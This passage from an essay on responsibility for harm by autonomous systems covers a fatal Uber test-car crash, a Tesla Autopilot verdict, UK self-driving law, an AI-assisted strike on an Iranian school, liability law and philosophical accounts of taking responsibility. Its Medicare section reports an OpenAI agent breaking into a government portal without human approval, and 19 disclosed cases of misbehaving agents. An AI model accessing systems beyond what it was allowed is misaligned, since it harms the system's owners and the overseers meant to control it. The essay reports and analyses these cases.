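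They also found serious failings at Uber. About five months before the crash, the company had stopped putting a second employee in each test car. It filmed its drivers, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings, which could have shown them that drivers were using phones. It had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking to avoid radar interference, although later tests suggested it might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. The company had no safety division, and its safety manager had no experience of safety management.

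The NTSB concluded that Vasquez's long distraction was a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that seldom fails. It gets stronger as the machine improves. In a separate statement, the board's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, pointed out that Vasquez had made the same trip 73 times without a crash. He called Herzberg's death "predictable and avoidable". The board listed two other contributing factors, Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs.

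A "probable cause" is not a verdict. The NTSB does not assign fault, and federal law bars its reports from civil trials for damages.

Officials began to direct criminal blame at Vasquez much earlier. Elish reports that soon after the crash, Tempe's police chief said that Uber would probably not be at fault, but did not rule out charges against the driver. The county's prosecutors had worked with Uber before, so they passed the case to Sheila Polk, the attorney for neighbouring Yavapai County. In a letter of 4 March, Polk (2019) wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, but gave no reasons. She returned the rest of the case to the original prosecutors and recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat should have seen. The NTSB did not adopt its report on Uber's failings until eight months later.

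The county then charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*. Her lawyers disputed the investigators' account, saying that she had been looking at Uber's messaging program on a work phone while the television show played on another phone on the passenger seat. They also argued that Uber should share the blame because a driver working alone would eventually have such a crash. The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez "had one job and one job only". Uber had settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash, as Meyer (2019) reported.

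If the NTSB is right about the phone, Vasquez could have stopped the car. Landsberg says she knew that the company prohibited phone use, so she seems culpable to some degree. But the managers who gave her a solitary and monotonous job could also have known what was likely to happen, since psychologists had studied complacency for decades. On Kiener's view, responsibility is not a fixed amount to be divided among people, so her fault does not reduce theirs. The criminal courts nevertheless punished only her. Because Polk gave no reasons, we cannot tell whether she thought Uber had done nothing wrong or only that its conduct was not a crime.

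### A jury divides the fault

A Florida jury took a harsher view of Tesla. The company's Autopilot can steer and control speed, but the driver must keep watching the road. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot in Key Largo when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour. It hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

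In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash and left most of the responsibility with McGee. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), the jurors awarded $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo as compensation. They added $200 million in punitive damages, which brought the verdict against Tesla to about $243 million. The compensation appears to be Tesla's 33% share of a total loss of about $129 million.

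Unlike Kiener, the jurors treated responsibility as a fixed total to be divided. This makes sense for compensation, because victims should not be compensated twice for the same loss. But the jurors also awarded punitive damages of nearly five times Tesla's share of the compensation, which suggests they thought the company deserved punishment for its own conduct, whatever McGee had done.

Tesla asked the court to throw out the verdict (Fortune, *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict*, 2025). Judge Beth Bloom refused in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict. Tesla's appeal is pending, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business organisation that supports the company. The Chamber objects that the verdict would require carmakers to install safety features that are not standard in the industry.

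The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have also sided with Tesla, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. They want the appeal court to overturn the verdict or, failing that, to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. That limit would be about $128 million if the court counted only Tesla's share of the compensation.

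McGee and Vasquez both seem to have had their attention on a phone when they should have been watching the road. The outcomes differed partly because the Arizona court had to decide whether one person had committed a crime, while the Florida jury had to decide whether a company owed money. Prosecutors have also charged Tesla drivers. According to LAist, California prosecutors charged one with vehicular manslaughter in 2022 after his car ran a red light on Autopilot and killed two people.

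### Britain moves responsibility to a company

Britain's Parliament has tried to settle in advance who is responsible for crashes. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the government can authorise a vehicle as self-driving if it can travel safely and legally with nobody monitoring it. Each authorised vehicle must have a company, called the authorised self-driving entity, that is responsible for how it drives.

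Under the Act, a "user-in-charge" is a person who sits where they could take control of the vehicle but is not controlling it while the self-driving feature is on. With some exceptions, the user-in-charge commits no offence if the car drives badly. The law firm SHMA describes the authorised company as primarily responsible for such offences. Vehicles that travel with no user-in-charge must also have a licensed operator overseeing them.

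These rules would not have protected Vasquez or McGee, who both had a duty to watch the road because her car was a prototype and his had only driver assistance. The immunity applies only when that duty has ended. It therefore prevents the arrangement Elish warns about, in which a company promotes a car's autonomy and then holds the person at the wheel responsible for everything it does. Carrilho notes in *UK Automated Vehicles Act* that the Act also makes it an offence to market driver assistance misleadingly as self-driving. The hardest cases will probably be crashes just after the car has handed control back, since a person who takes the wheel is no longer a user-in-charge.

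The immunity has probably not protected anyone yet. The official text marks the relevant sections as "prospective", and they were not in force when the Act became law. Simmons & Simmons' *Liability to Licensing* (February 2026) described detailed regulations the government still had to introduce, and Carrilho's summary from September describes full implementation as still to come. So the Act shows how a legislature can assign responsibility in advance, but not yet how well this works after a death.

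### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, an American strike hit a girls' school in the Iranian town of Minab. A UN mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). At least 123 of the dead were children.

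The American military was using Maven, a targeting system from the software company Palantir. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. If so, whoever approved the strike was in much the same position as Sparrow's pilot, who decides whether to fire but relies on software to identify the target.

The causes of the strike on the Iranian school are known only from press reports. Officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review attributed it to flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI, according to a Bloomberg account relayed in Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026). Erfan's headline goes further than the officials did, since they listed AI as only one of several factors. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) also mentions ignored warnings.

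The Pentagon began investigating the strike in March and interviewed service members who had taken part, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November, nearly nine months after the strike.

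Even the human's role is known publicly only from general statements. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. That is probably true, but the public does not know who approved the target, what the screen showed or how long the decision took. Without these facts, nobody outside the military can judge whether that person is culpable. Someone who had a few minutes and an old photograph that looked current might have a good excuse, but someone who had read a warning that the building was a school would have none.

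The companies have accepted no blame. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude model at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026).

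Amodei's first remark shows how human approval can make it harder to tell who is responsible. The developer can blame the officer who approved the target, and the officer can blame the software that recommended it. His second remark shows that a developer may also be unable to explain its part in a harm if the deployer keeps its operations secret.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an AI agent belonging to OpenAI broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported that it accessed public and non-public files. No human had approved the break-in. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called its direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

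Albanese looked to OpenAI for an explanation. He complained that the company had taken "way too long" to reveal the breach, which his government did not hear about until September (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). In October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary committee on AI, apologised to members of Parliament and described new measures to control the company's agents (White, *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*). OpenAI also admitted that its first responses "fell short" (Information Age, 2026, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*).

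OpenAI answered within weeks of the public learning about the breach, but months after the breach itself. People could not demand an explanation for a breach they had not heard of. A duty to report such incidents promptly would have helped, without restricting what the agent could do.

Australian officials faced questions too, though OpenAI still had to answer for its agent. Jha (2026), in *What does the OpenAI Medicare hack reveal about Australia's cyber security?*, asked who is responsible for keeping government systems secure. Information Age, in *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), used emails and text messages to trace delays in Canberra as well.

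Kwon apologized, but whether anyone at OpenAI was culpable depends on what the company could have foreseen in June and what precautions it took. Each incident makes it harder to claim that nobody could have expected such behaviour. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Most dated from May or June.

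### With more human involvement or less?

The table compares what four of these cases had produced by late 2026.

| Case | Human's part | Punishment | Public answer | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe | Watched the car | Probation for the driver | The driver in court, and a federal report on Uber | Settlement from Uber |
| Key Largo | Drove with assistance | $200 million against Tesla, under appeal | Tesla in court | $42.6 million from Tesla, under appeal |
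| Minab | Apparently approved the target | None publicly known | Findings unpublished | None publicly known |
| Medicare portal | Did not approve the act | None publicly known | OpenAI before Parliament | None publicly known |

More human involvement did not make responsibility clearer in these cases. In Tempe, it gave prosecutors an obvious person to charge, but investigators had found fault with the driver, her employer and the state. In Minab, humans apparently made the final decision, but the public still does not know who they were. OpenAI, which had no supervisor to blame, gave the clearest answer about who was responsible.

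There are possible explanations for this besides the lack of a supervisor. The agent belonged to the company that had built it, so there was no separate deployer to share responsibility. But Uber had also built and was running its own car, and in that case the driver drew much of the blame away from the company. The harms also differed enormously, and a company risks much less by apologizing for a breach with minor effects than by admitting fault for a death. Wartime secrecy may explain the silence about Minab better than anything to do with AI. Vasquez's case took five years to reach a plea, so the two cases from 2026 may look quite different in 2031.

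Four prominent cases cannot show what usually happens. All four also ended in harm, and there is usually no trial or inquiry when a supervisor brakes in time or rejects a bad target, so cases like these cannot show how many harms supervisors prevent. A limit on autonomy could save many lives and still leave the wrong person blamed when it fails.

The outcomes are also weak evidence of who deserved blame. Vasquez pleaded guilty to a lesser crime while facing a homicide charge, and defendants may accept such bargains for many reasons. A jury's figure of 33% determines how damages are divided, and an appeal court may yet overturn it. The NTSB's report is more useful for judging who deserved blame, even though the board does not assign fault, because it records what the driver could see, how long she had to react and what her managers had neglected. No comparable account of Minab is public.

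## Can a deployer take responsibility for a machine it does not control?

The last premise of the argument for limits is that no milder measure would work as well as restricting the machine. One milder measure would be for a hospital to let its AI purchasing agent place orders without approval, and to announce beforehand that the hospital takes responsibility for whatever the agent buys. The question is whether such a declaration can make someone responsible who otherwise would not be. In everyday speech, "taking responsibility" often means owning up to something one was already responsible for.

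### A blank cheque

In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens (2013) argue that a deployer can take responsibility for a machine it does not control. They agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for everything that happens in a war, and that neither the programmers nor the robot can be. But they don't think this rules out autonomous weapons, because a person of high standing, such as a general or a president, could agree in advance to take the blame and punishment for whatever the robots do. They call this "blank check" responsibility, since the person accepts it without knowing how much blame or punishment will follow.

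Only the agreement needs to connect the signatory with what the robots do. Champagne and Tonkens compare this to the link between the word "chair" and actual chairs, which exists only because people have agreed on it. They admit that scapegoating works the same way, since a scapegoat is also blamed without having caused anything. In their view, the signatory differs from a scapegoat because she consents. She knows the risks, is free to refuse, and gets the prestige of high office in return. If someone forces her to sign, that person is responsible instead.

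If nobody will sign, the army should not deploy the robots, so the proposal could lead to the same result as Sparrow's. Champagne and Tonkens, who do not endorse such weapons, suggest asking serving officers whether they would sign. They also answer the cynical objection that the army might find a new volunteer after every massacre. They reply that volunteers will become scarcer with each disaster, and that using the robots with nobody responsible would hardly be better.

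Their precedents are less similar to the signatory's case than they suggest. They cite ship's captains, who accept blame for their officers' conduct as part of the job, and patients who consent to take part in medical research. But a captain can train and discipline her officers, so their misconduct may mean that she neglected her own duties. A patient who joins a trial accepts a risk to her own body, whereas the signatory accepts blame for the deaths of other people, who have not consented.

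### Can people make themselves culpable?

Kiener objects that blame requires a fault, and nobody can acquire a fault by announcing it. Suppose the robots kill some surrendering soldiers. If the signatory was careless, she is culpable whether or not she signed, so the declaration is superfluous. If she took every proper precaution, the declaration is ineffective because signing it cannot make her blameworthy. Kiener thinks this holds on all the main theories of blame. Some philosophers think that to blame a person is to judge her badly, and others that it is to resent her or to stop treating her as a friend. Each of these responses makes sense only if she did something wrong.

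Champagne and Tonkens could reply that it is wrong to accept responsibility in advance for whatever an unpredictable weapon does. That may well be true, but then the commander is culpable because she used the weapon recklessly, and she would be just as culpable if she had never accepted responsibility for it.

Asking for a signature can still affect culpability indirectly. Champagne and Tonkens want the signatory to be fully aware that the robots make their own decisions. If the army briefs her on everything that went wrong in testing, she cannot later say that she didn't know about it. The briefing helps her meet the knowledge condition, but the army could give it without asking her to sign.

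### Is it fair to punish a volunteer?

The law sometimes convicts people without proof of fault, so a legislature could make signatories criminally liable even if they were blameless. Kiener considers and rejects this. Crimes of strict liability are usually minor offences that carry little stigma, but a conviction for killing prisoners carries an enormous stigma. The law also usually puts such burdens on those who gain most from a dangerous activity, and a commander is not the person who gains most from a war.

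A commander who accepts the post has consented, which seems to make punishing her fairer. But when she accepts, she cannot foresee what the robots will do, and afterwards she has no further choice. Kiener thinks Champagne and Tonkens face a dilemma. The more freedom a commander has to refuse, the fairer it is to punish her, but the less certain it is that anyone will be responsible. Champagne and Tonkens have a good answer, because under their proposal the robots stay out of the war if she refuses.

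A harder objection to answer is that punishing someone for what she could not control is unfair even if she agrees to it. A person who loses a bet can't complain about having to pay, partly because paying does not imply that she did anything wrong, as criminal punishment does. If a mother offered to serve her son's prison sentence and the court accepted, she could hardly complain, but the court would still be punishing an innocent woman. Champagne and Tonkens write that some fair retribution is better than none, but families who want a guilty person punished do not get this when a blameless volunteer goes to prison.

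### The moral gambit

In 2022 Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard made a more cautious proposal. According to Chomanski's *A Moral Bind?* (2023), they would let armies use an autonomous weapon only if a person accepts responsibility beforehand for actions that nobody could have predicted or intended. They call this a "moral gambit", in which the person hopes the weapon will do nothing terrible but accepts the blame if it does.

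Champagne and Tonkens treat accepting blame as part of holding high office. Taddeo and Blanchard call accepting responsibility for an autonomous weapon's actions a "moral gambit". They insist that armies may not order anyone to take it or attach it to a rank, because they want people to accept responsibility personally, as a judgement on their own character. In their view, designers and developers who knowingly work on the weapon also take the gambit, but the officers who deploy it do so only if they could have decided not to.

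The armed forces must help make the gamble reasonable. Taddeo and Blanchard recommend that they buy weapons whose software people can interpret directly, test how predictable these weapons are, train those who decide on their use, and keep records of how each weapon was developed and bought. The forces should also justify each use as necessary, keep the risk of deaths as low as possible, set up a procedure for redress, and have the whole process audited.

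Even then, Taddeo and Blanchard permit the gambit only for non-lethal weapons, meaning those used to disable people or equipment, though they may sometimes kill by accident. Someone who took the gambit with a lethal weapon would be gambling with other people's lives. Civilians have a right not to be attacked at all, and soldiers may accept that the enemy will try to kill them, but not that they will die because someone's gamble failed. Taddeo and Blanchard therefore do not offer an alternative to a ban on the weapons that worried Sparrow.

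Kiener's objection to the blank cheque also applies to the gambit. Suppose a designer follows every recommendation and the weapon still does something nobody could have foreseen. She took a risk and was unlucky, but it is hard to say what she did wrong. The recommendations seem more valuable than the act of acceptance, because they would help people foresee more of what the weapon might do, and anyone who ignored them would probably be culpable with or without a gambit.

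### Taking on a duty to answer

Kiener thinks people can make themselves answerable by declaration, though they cannot make themselves culpable. He compares this to promising to help a friend move house, which creates a duty that did not exist before. Someone involved with a harmful machine can similarly take on a duty to explain what happened, apologise, look after the injured and prevent it from happening again. Unlike Champagne and Tonkens, Kiener thinks people can also do this after the harm has happened.

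Kiener builds on the philosopher David Owens, who argues that promises exist because people have an interest in controlling what others owe them. Someone who has been promised something can insist on it or release the other person from the promise. Kiener thinks victims have a similar interest in being owed an explanation, which they can then demand or let go. An insurer that only pays them treats their injury much like storm damage, for which no one owes an explanation.

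The philosopher David Enoch holds that people can take responsibility only for what lies at the edges of their own agency. The lorry driver can take responsibility for the child he hit, for example, but not for the movements of the planets. Kiener finds the idea of an edge too vague and asks instead whether the person was involved in developing or using the machine. Someone who was not involved could not explain much, and the victims might feel insulted if he tried.

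Kiener assumes here that a machine can cause harm for which nobody is answerable. Elsewhere, he claims that everyone who contributed to a harm is already answerable. If so, a declaration of responsibility is still useful because it gives the victim one person to approach instead of dozens.

The objection that nobody can create responsibility just by declaring it is much weaker here, since people routinely create duties by promising. It still has some force for apologies. An engineer who had nothing to do with a bridge collapse can promise to explain it to the victims, but her promise cannot make her the right person to apologise. If an apology from the hospital would be appropriate, this seems to be because its agent ordered the drug, not because the hospital declared itself responsible.

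*Mind the Gap* (Goetze 2022) centres on this kind of connection. Suppose that at a family dinner, a child angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap. The parents did not do it, but if they only told the child off, as someone at the next table might, they would seem not to understand what it means to be a parent. They should also apologise, check that the cousin is unhurt and help to clean up. Drawing on Enoch, Goetze says that people are morally *entangled* with another's behaviour when it is unclear where their own agency ends and the other's begins.

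Engineers are entangled in this way with the machines they build. Even if a machine learns by itself, they choose its data, set its goal and decide when its training is complete. The officers and politicians who deploy a weapon are entangled with it too. Goetze thinks all of them owe the victims a response, which may include an apology, an explanation and compensation. The engineers might also have to change the system, or even give up military work. On this view, people who take responsibility are fulfilling a duty they already have rather than creating one, so the objection does not arise.

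Entanglement comes in degrees. Parents must take responsibility for their child, but a citizen whose country commits war crimes may have only some reason to take responsibility for them. According to Goetze, the degree depends on how important the connection is to the person's identity. This seems to imply, oddly, that an engineer who regards building weapons as just a job is less entangled than a colleague who takes pride in it. Goetze could reply that both have the same professional duties, but then their role would matter more than their identity.

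Conradie and Nagel, in *Taking responsibility for the outcomes of autonomous technologies* (2025), ground taking responsibility in relationships and trust. This account fits a hospital well, because patients have to rely on it and would have less reason to trust it if it blamed its software for their injuries. Their trust also gives the hospital a reason to take responsibility itself, rather than leave that to an engineer they have never met. The account fits war less well, because a commander usually has no such relationship with the people her weapon might kill.

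Kiener admits that nobody might take responsibility if doing so is voluntary, but he thinks refusing can be wrong when the harm is severe and nobody else can answer for it. He would also let organisations make answerability a condition of certain jobs. He considers this fair because having to explain oneself is a much lighter burden than punishment.

### Paying a clerk to take the blame

An organisation might abuse these ideas by paying a junior employee to sign. Champagne and Tonkens require a signatory of high rank, which would prevent this if everyone followed the rule. But they describe the organisation as exchanging prestige for the signature, and it could offer money instead. Suppose a company saves £1 million a year by letting a machine act alone, and pays a clerk £20,000 a year to accept the blame for the machine's mistakes. The clerk agrees freely, but he becomes a moral crumple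 zone for the managers who decide how safe the machine is. They now have less to fear, so the arrangement weakens the incentive that a blank cheque should create.

Taddeo and Blanchard's conditions would exclude a clerk who does not understand the machine or has no say in its use. Kiener's test is less strict and would admit a clerk who operates the machine every day, because that clerk is involved in its use. But Kiener adds that taking responsibility is more valuable when the person was close to the harm or contributed something important to it.

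A clerk would also be a poor choice to answer for the machine, because he could not tell a victim why the company bought it or have it changed. Whoever takes on this duty should therefore have access to the records and authority over the machine. If Kiener is right that one person's taking responsibility does not leave less for others, the managers owe the victims just as much after the clerk has signed as before.

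### Can a company take responsibility?

The hospital would not need to pick an employee if it could take responsibility as an organisation. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that some organisations, such as companies and states, are agents, because they act on something like beliefs and goals and social scientists need to treat them as agents to explain what they do. To be responsible for its actions, an agent must also be able to make moral judgements and act on them, have enough information to judge its choices, and control which one it makes. List thinks a well-organised company can meet these conditions, for example through an ethics committee and a compliance department.

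This would help with the problem of many hands. List suggests that after the *Herald of Free Enterprise* disaster, holding the ferry company itself responsible might have closed the gap. Individuals who knowingly acted for the company, authorised its conduct or designed its procedures would still be responsible for their own part.

List thinks machines might one day meet the same conditions. Until they do, regulators should let AI systems make high-stakes decisions on their own only if the systems' legal representatives take full responsibility, backed if necessary by assets or insurance. Nobody should escape the consequences by blaming the algorithm. The financial backing is important because a company could otherwise use a subsidiary with no money as its equivalent of the clerk, letting it accept responsibility for the machine.

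In *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, Da Silva responds to List by arguing that an agreement to transfer responsibility can plausibly fill a gap only by relying on rules for holding groups responsible, and that these rules need their own justification. If so, the agreement does little by itself to fill the gap. If everyone at the hospital took proper care and its procedures were good, the hospital was no more at fault than its staff. Treating an organisation as an agent can only reveal a fault that already exists in how it works, though that fault may be larger than any individual's.

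Organisations are also hard to punish. Champagne and Tonkens point out that fining a company works only because it hurts people, such as those who would have shared the profits. Fining a public hospital might mainly hurt its patients. Answering for a harm is easier, since an organisation can do so through someone with the authority to speak for it. OpenAI did this when its chief strategy officer apologised to Australian members of Parliament.

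### What the hospital can promise

In Version A of the hospital case, the purchasing agent places orders on its own. Before deploying the agent, the hospital's board could declare that it will investigate any injury linked to one of the agent's orders, tell the patient what it finds, apologise, and correct the agent. It could name the chief pharmacist as the contact and give her access to the agent's log and the power to switch it off. The patient with kidney disease would then know whom to ask and could insist on a reply.

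The chief pharmacist's reply would still be incomplete. She could explain why the hospital let the agent order alone and what it had checked beforehand, but not why the agent chose this manufacturer, because the log does not record its reasons. Before deploying the agent, a hospital that took its declaration seriously would therefore ask the software company for better records, which would not restrict what the agent may order.

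Such a declaration may give the patient a better answer than the approval step in Version B. A pharmacist who had 96 seconds for the order can say little more than that she approved it in a hurry. The chief pharmacist could also explain how the hospital had decided to use the agent and what it would now change.

Whether anyone is to blame still depends on whether the hospital and the software company took proper care, not on the board's declaration.

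The board could also promise to pay for the patient's care, but the patient would then depend on the hospital's willingness to make that promise. A hospital that saves money by not checking its purchasing agent is probably less willing than most, so the patients at greatest risk may be the least likely to get an answer or a payment.

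## Can the law make deployers answer without limiting autonomy?

A hospital can choose whether to promise compensation for any injury its AI purchasing agent causes, but a law could require it to pay. If such a law got victims compensated and kept deployers careful, there would be less reason to restrict what AI systems may do. How well it would work depends largely on what a victim has to prove.

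In Version A of the hospital case, the agent orders alone, and a patient with kidney disease suffers a lasting injury. The table shows what the patient would have to prove under four kinds of rule, and who would then pay.

| Rule | What the patient must prove | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Someone with a duty of care was careless, and this caused a foreseeable injury | Whoever was careless |
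| Product liability | The agent was defective, and the defect caused the injury | The software company |
| Employer's liability | An employee wrongfully caused the injury in the course of work | The hospital |
| Strict liability for deployers | The agent's order caused the injury | The hospital |

Strict liability already applies to some owners of dangerous animals and to unusually dangerous activities. Neither California's AB 316 nor the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, the main new laws on harm from AI, extends strict liability to everyone who deploys an AI agent.

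### Proving carelessness

Most accident victims sue for negligence. They must show that the defendant had a duty to take care, breached it by creating an unreasonable risk of foreseeable harm, and so caused the injury, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025).

The patient could easily show that the hospital had a duty to take care of its patients, but not that it was careless. In *Mind the Gaps*, Burton, Habli and colleagues (2019) think a victim might argue under English law that a deployer must choose a suitable system, keep it up to date and monitor it. But they expect that a deployer who follows the manufacturer's guidance will rarely be at fault, because nobody can see how the system reaches its decisions.

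A claim against the software company would be difficult too. The patient would have to show that the company designed or tested the agent badly and should have foreseen the danger when it delivered it. Even then the claim might fail. Burton and colleagues note that a manufacturer may knowingly sell a risky product if people want it, reasonable spending could not make it safer, and its dangers are not out of proportion to its benefits. This resembles Simpson and Müller's idea of a tolerance level. If everyone took proper care, nobody was negligent and the patient bears the loss, which Burton and colleagues call a *liability gap*.

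Courts also face the dispute about how precisely a person must foresee a harm. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) discusses the suggestion that courts treat failures of AI systems as foreseeable in general, even if nobody could have predicted the particular failure. Yao thinks this would help show that a company had a duty of care, but would not determine how a court should divide fault between developer and user.

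### A chatbot's promise

Fault is sometimes easy to prove. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket, even if they had already travelled, but the page it linked to ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for 1,630.36 Canadian dollars, and the airline refused a partial refund.

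In the small-claims decision *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He called this "a remarkable submission" and said the chatbot was just part of the airline's website.

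Rivers treated the case as negligent misrepresentation rather than strict liability. Negligent misrepresentation requires a customer to show that the company owed them a duty of care and carelessly gave them misleading information, and that they reasonably relied on it and lost money. But Moffatt did not have to explain how the chatbot worked or why it made the mistake, and Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about either. Rivers found the airline careless partly because it could not say why customers should have to check one part of its website against another.

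A company that cannot explain its machine may therefore lose because of its ignorance, whereas Matthias treats ignorance as an excuse. However, a small-claims decision does not bind other courts. An airline can also check a chatbot's answers against its own rules much more easily than a hospital can check a drug order against every patient's medical condition.

### California bars one excuse

Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed somebody may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Lawmakers passed the bill as a precaution, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to EPIC, an American privacy organisation. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025) mentions Air Canada's attempt to make such an argument, but no defendant who had succeeded with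 one.

TechNet, an industry group, feared that the bill would create strict liability for any harm involving AI. The Assembly committee replied that the bill does not change the basis for liability. A victim must still prove negligence or whatever else the claim requires. Under the final text, defendants may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

The permission to present evidence about foreseeability is important. In May 2025 the Assembly committee quoted another committee's analysis, which expected defendants to argue that an AI had acted unforeseeably and said the bill sought to prevent that argument. Industry groups objected that courts might exclude relevant evidence. In September the Senate amended the bill to clarify which defences and evidence it leaves open, and the law now expressly allows evidence about foreseeability.

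In a Californian court, the software company therefore could not argue that its purchasing agent had acted on its own. It could still argue, much as Matthias's lift manufacturer does, that nobody could have foreseen that the agent would learn to favour this manufacturer. AB 316 blocks the first excuse, which is closer to Sparrow's argument, more effectively than the second. Yao adds that the law leaves open how to divide responsibility between the user and the developer.

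### Products that keep learning

The European Union has gone further, at least against developers. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products even if they were not at fault, and it counts software as a product. It applies to products that first reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. Its preamble, in the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), adds that cloud-based software is covered and that providers of AI systems count as manufacturers.

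Under the older European rules, Matthias's lift manufacturer would probably have had a good defence. Burton and colleagues describe the British version, a 1987 Act under which a manufacturer is not liable for a defect that arises after it has supplied the product. It is extremely difficult to prove that a machine that kept learning was already defective when it left the factory.

The new directive removes this defence for software that the manufacturer still controls, for instance because it can still send updates. Courts must also consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that gives a product "the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable for the harm this causes. Unpredictability may still show that nobody at the company is to blame, but it no longer generally excuses the manufacturer from paying compensation.

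The patient would still have to prove that the agent was defective, meaning less safe than the public is entitled to expect. A trained human buyer would probably have compared the preservatives, so the patient could argue that the public is entitled to expect the same of software that buys drugs. Once the patient has made a plausible case, the company must disclose the relevant evidence it holds. If it does not, the court presumes that the agent was defective. The court must also presume that the agent was defective, or that the defect caused the injury, if the patient shows that this is likely but excessively difficult to prove. The patient need not explain how the agent works. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

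The company can also avoid liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. This defence might protect the maker of the self-driving car that learned to misjudge cyclists, depending largely on whether a court describes the defect as that specific error or as a general tendency to learn dangerous behaviour. Burton and colleagues say that courts have applied the older version of this defence narrowly, and the directive lets member states remove it for certain kinds of product.

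In Version B, a pharmacist approves the order, and she may have been careless. But under the directive, a third party's mistake does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim. The pharmacist therefore cannot serve as a moral crumple zone for the company, at least where compensation is concerned.

However, the directive does not cover purely financial losses, invasions of privacy or discrimination. It covers death, injury, and damage to private property and data. Moffatt could not have used it to recover the price of a ticket, and April, the applicant whom a biased hiring program ranked last, could not have used it to claim for discrimination. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan makes clients bear the losses its AI agent causes. Companies cannot use a contract to escape liability for harm the directive covers, but this rule does not protect clients from purely financial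 losses.

The other gap concerns deployers. A hospital that only uses an agent is not a manufacturer and owes nothing under the directive. It would count as a manufacturer if it had built the agent for its own use or sold it under its own name, and it could count as one if it used the agent after substantially modifying it outside the software company's control.

Member states must implement the directive in national law by 9 December 2026. Austria looks certain to be late. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reported on 4 December that the government had not yet put a bill before parliament.

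### The directive that Europe dropped

Someone in Europe who wants to sue a deployer must therefore usually rely on national law and prove fault. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make this easier, but later withdrew it. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*, victims would have needed less evidence, courts could have requested evidence from AI providers, and under certain conditions courts would have presumed causation.

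According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, one of the Parliament's committees called the proposal premature and unnecessary. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would drop the proposal because it thought governments were unlikely to agree, and formally withdrew it that October.

*Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for liability rules after incidents involving AI agents. The parties that support Commission president Ursula von der Leyen are divided over them, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). One Green member of the Parliament said, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative."

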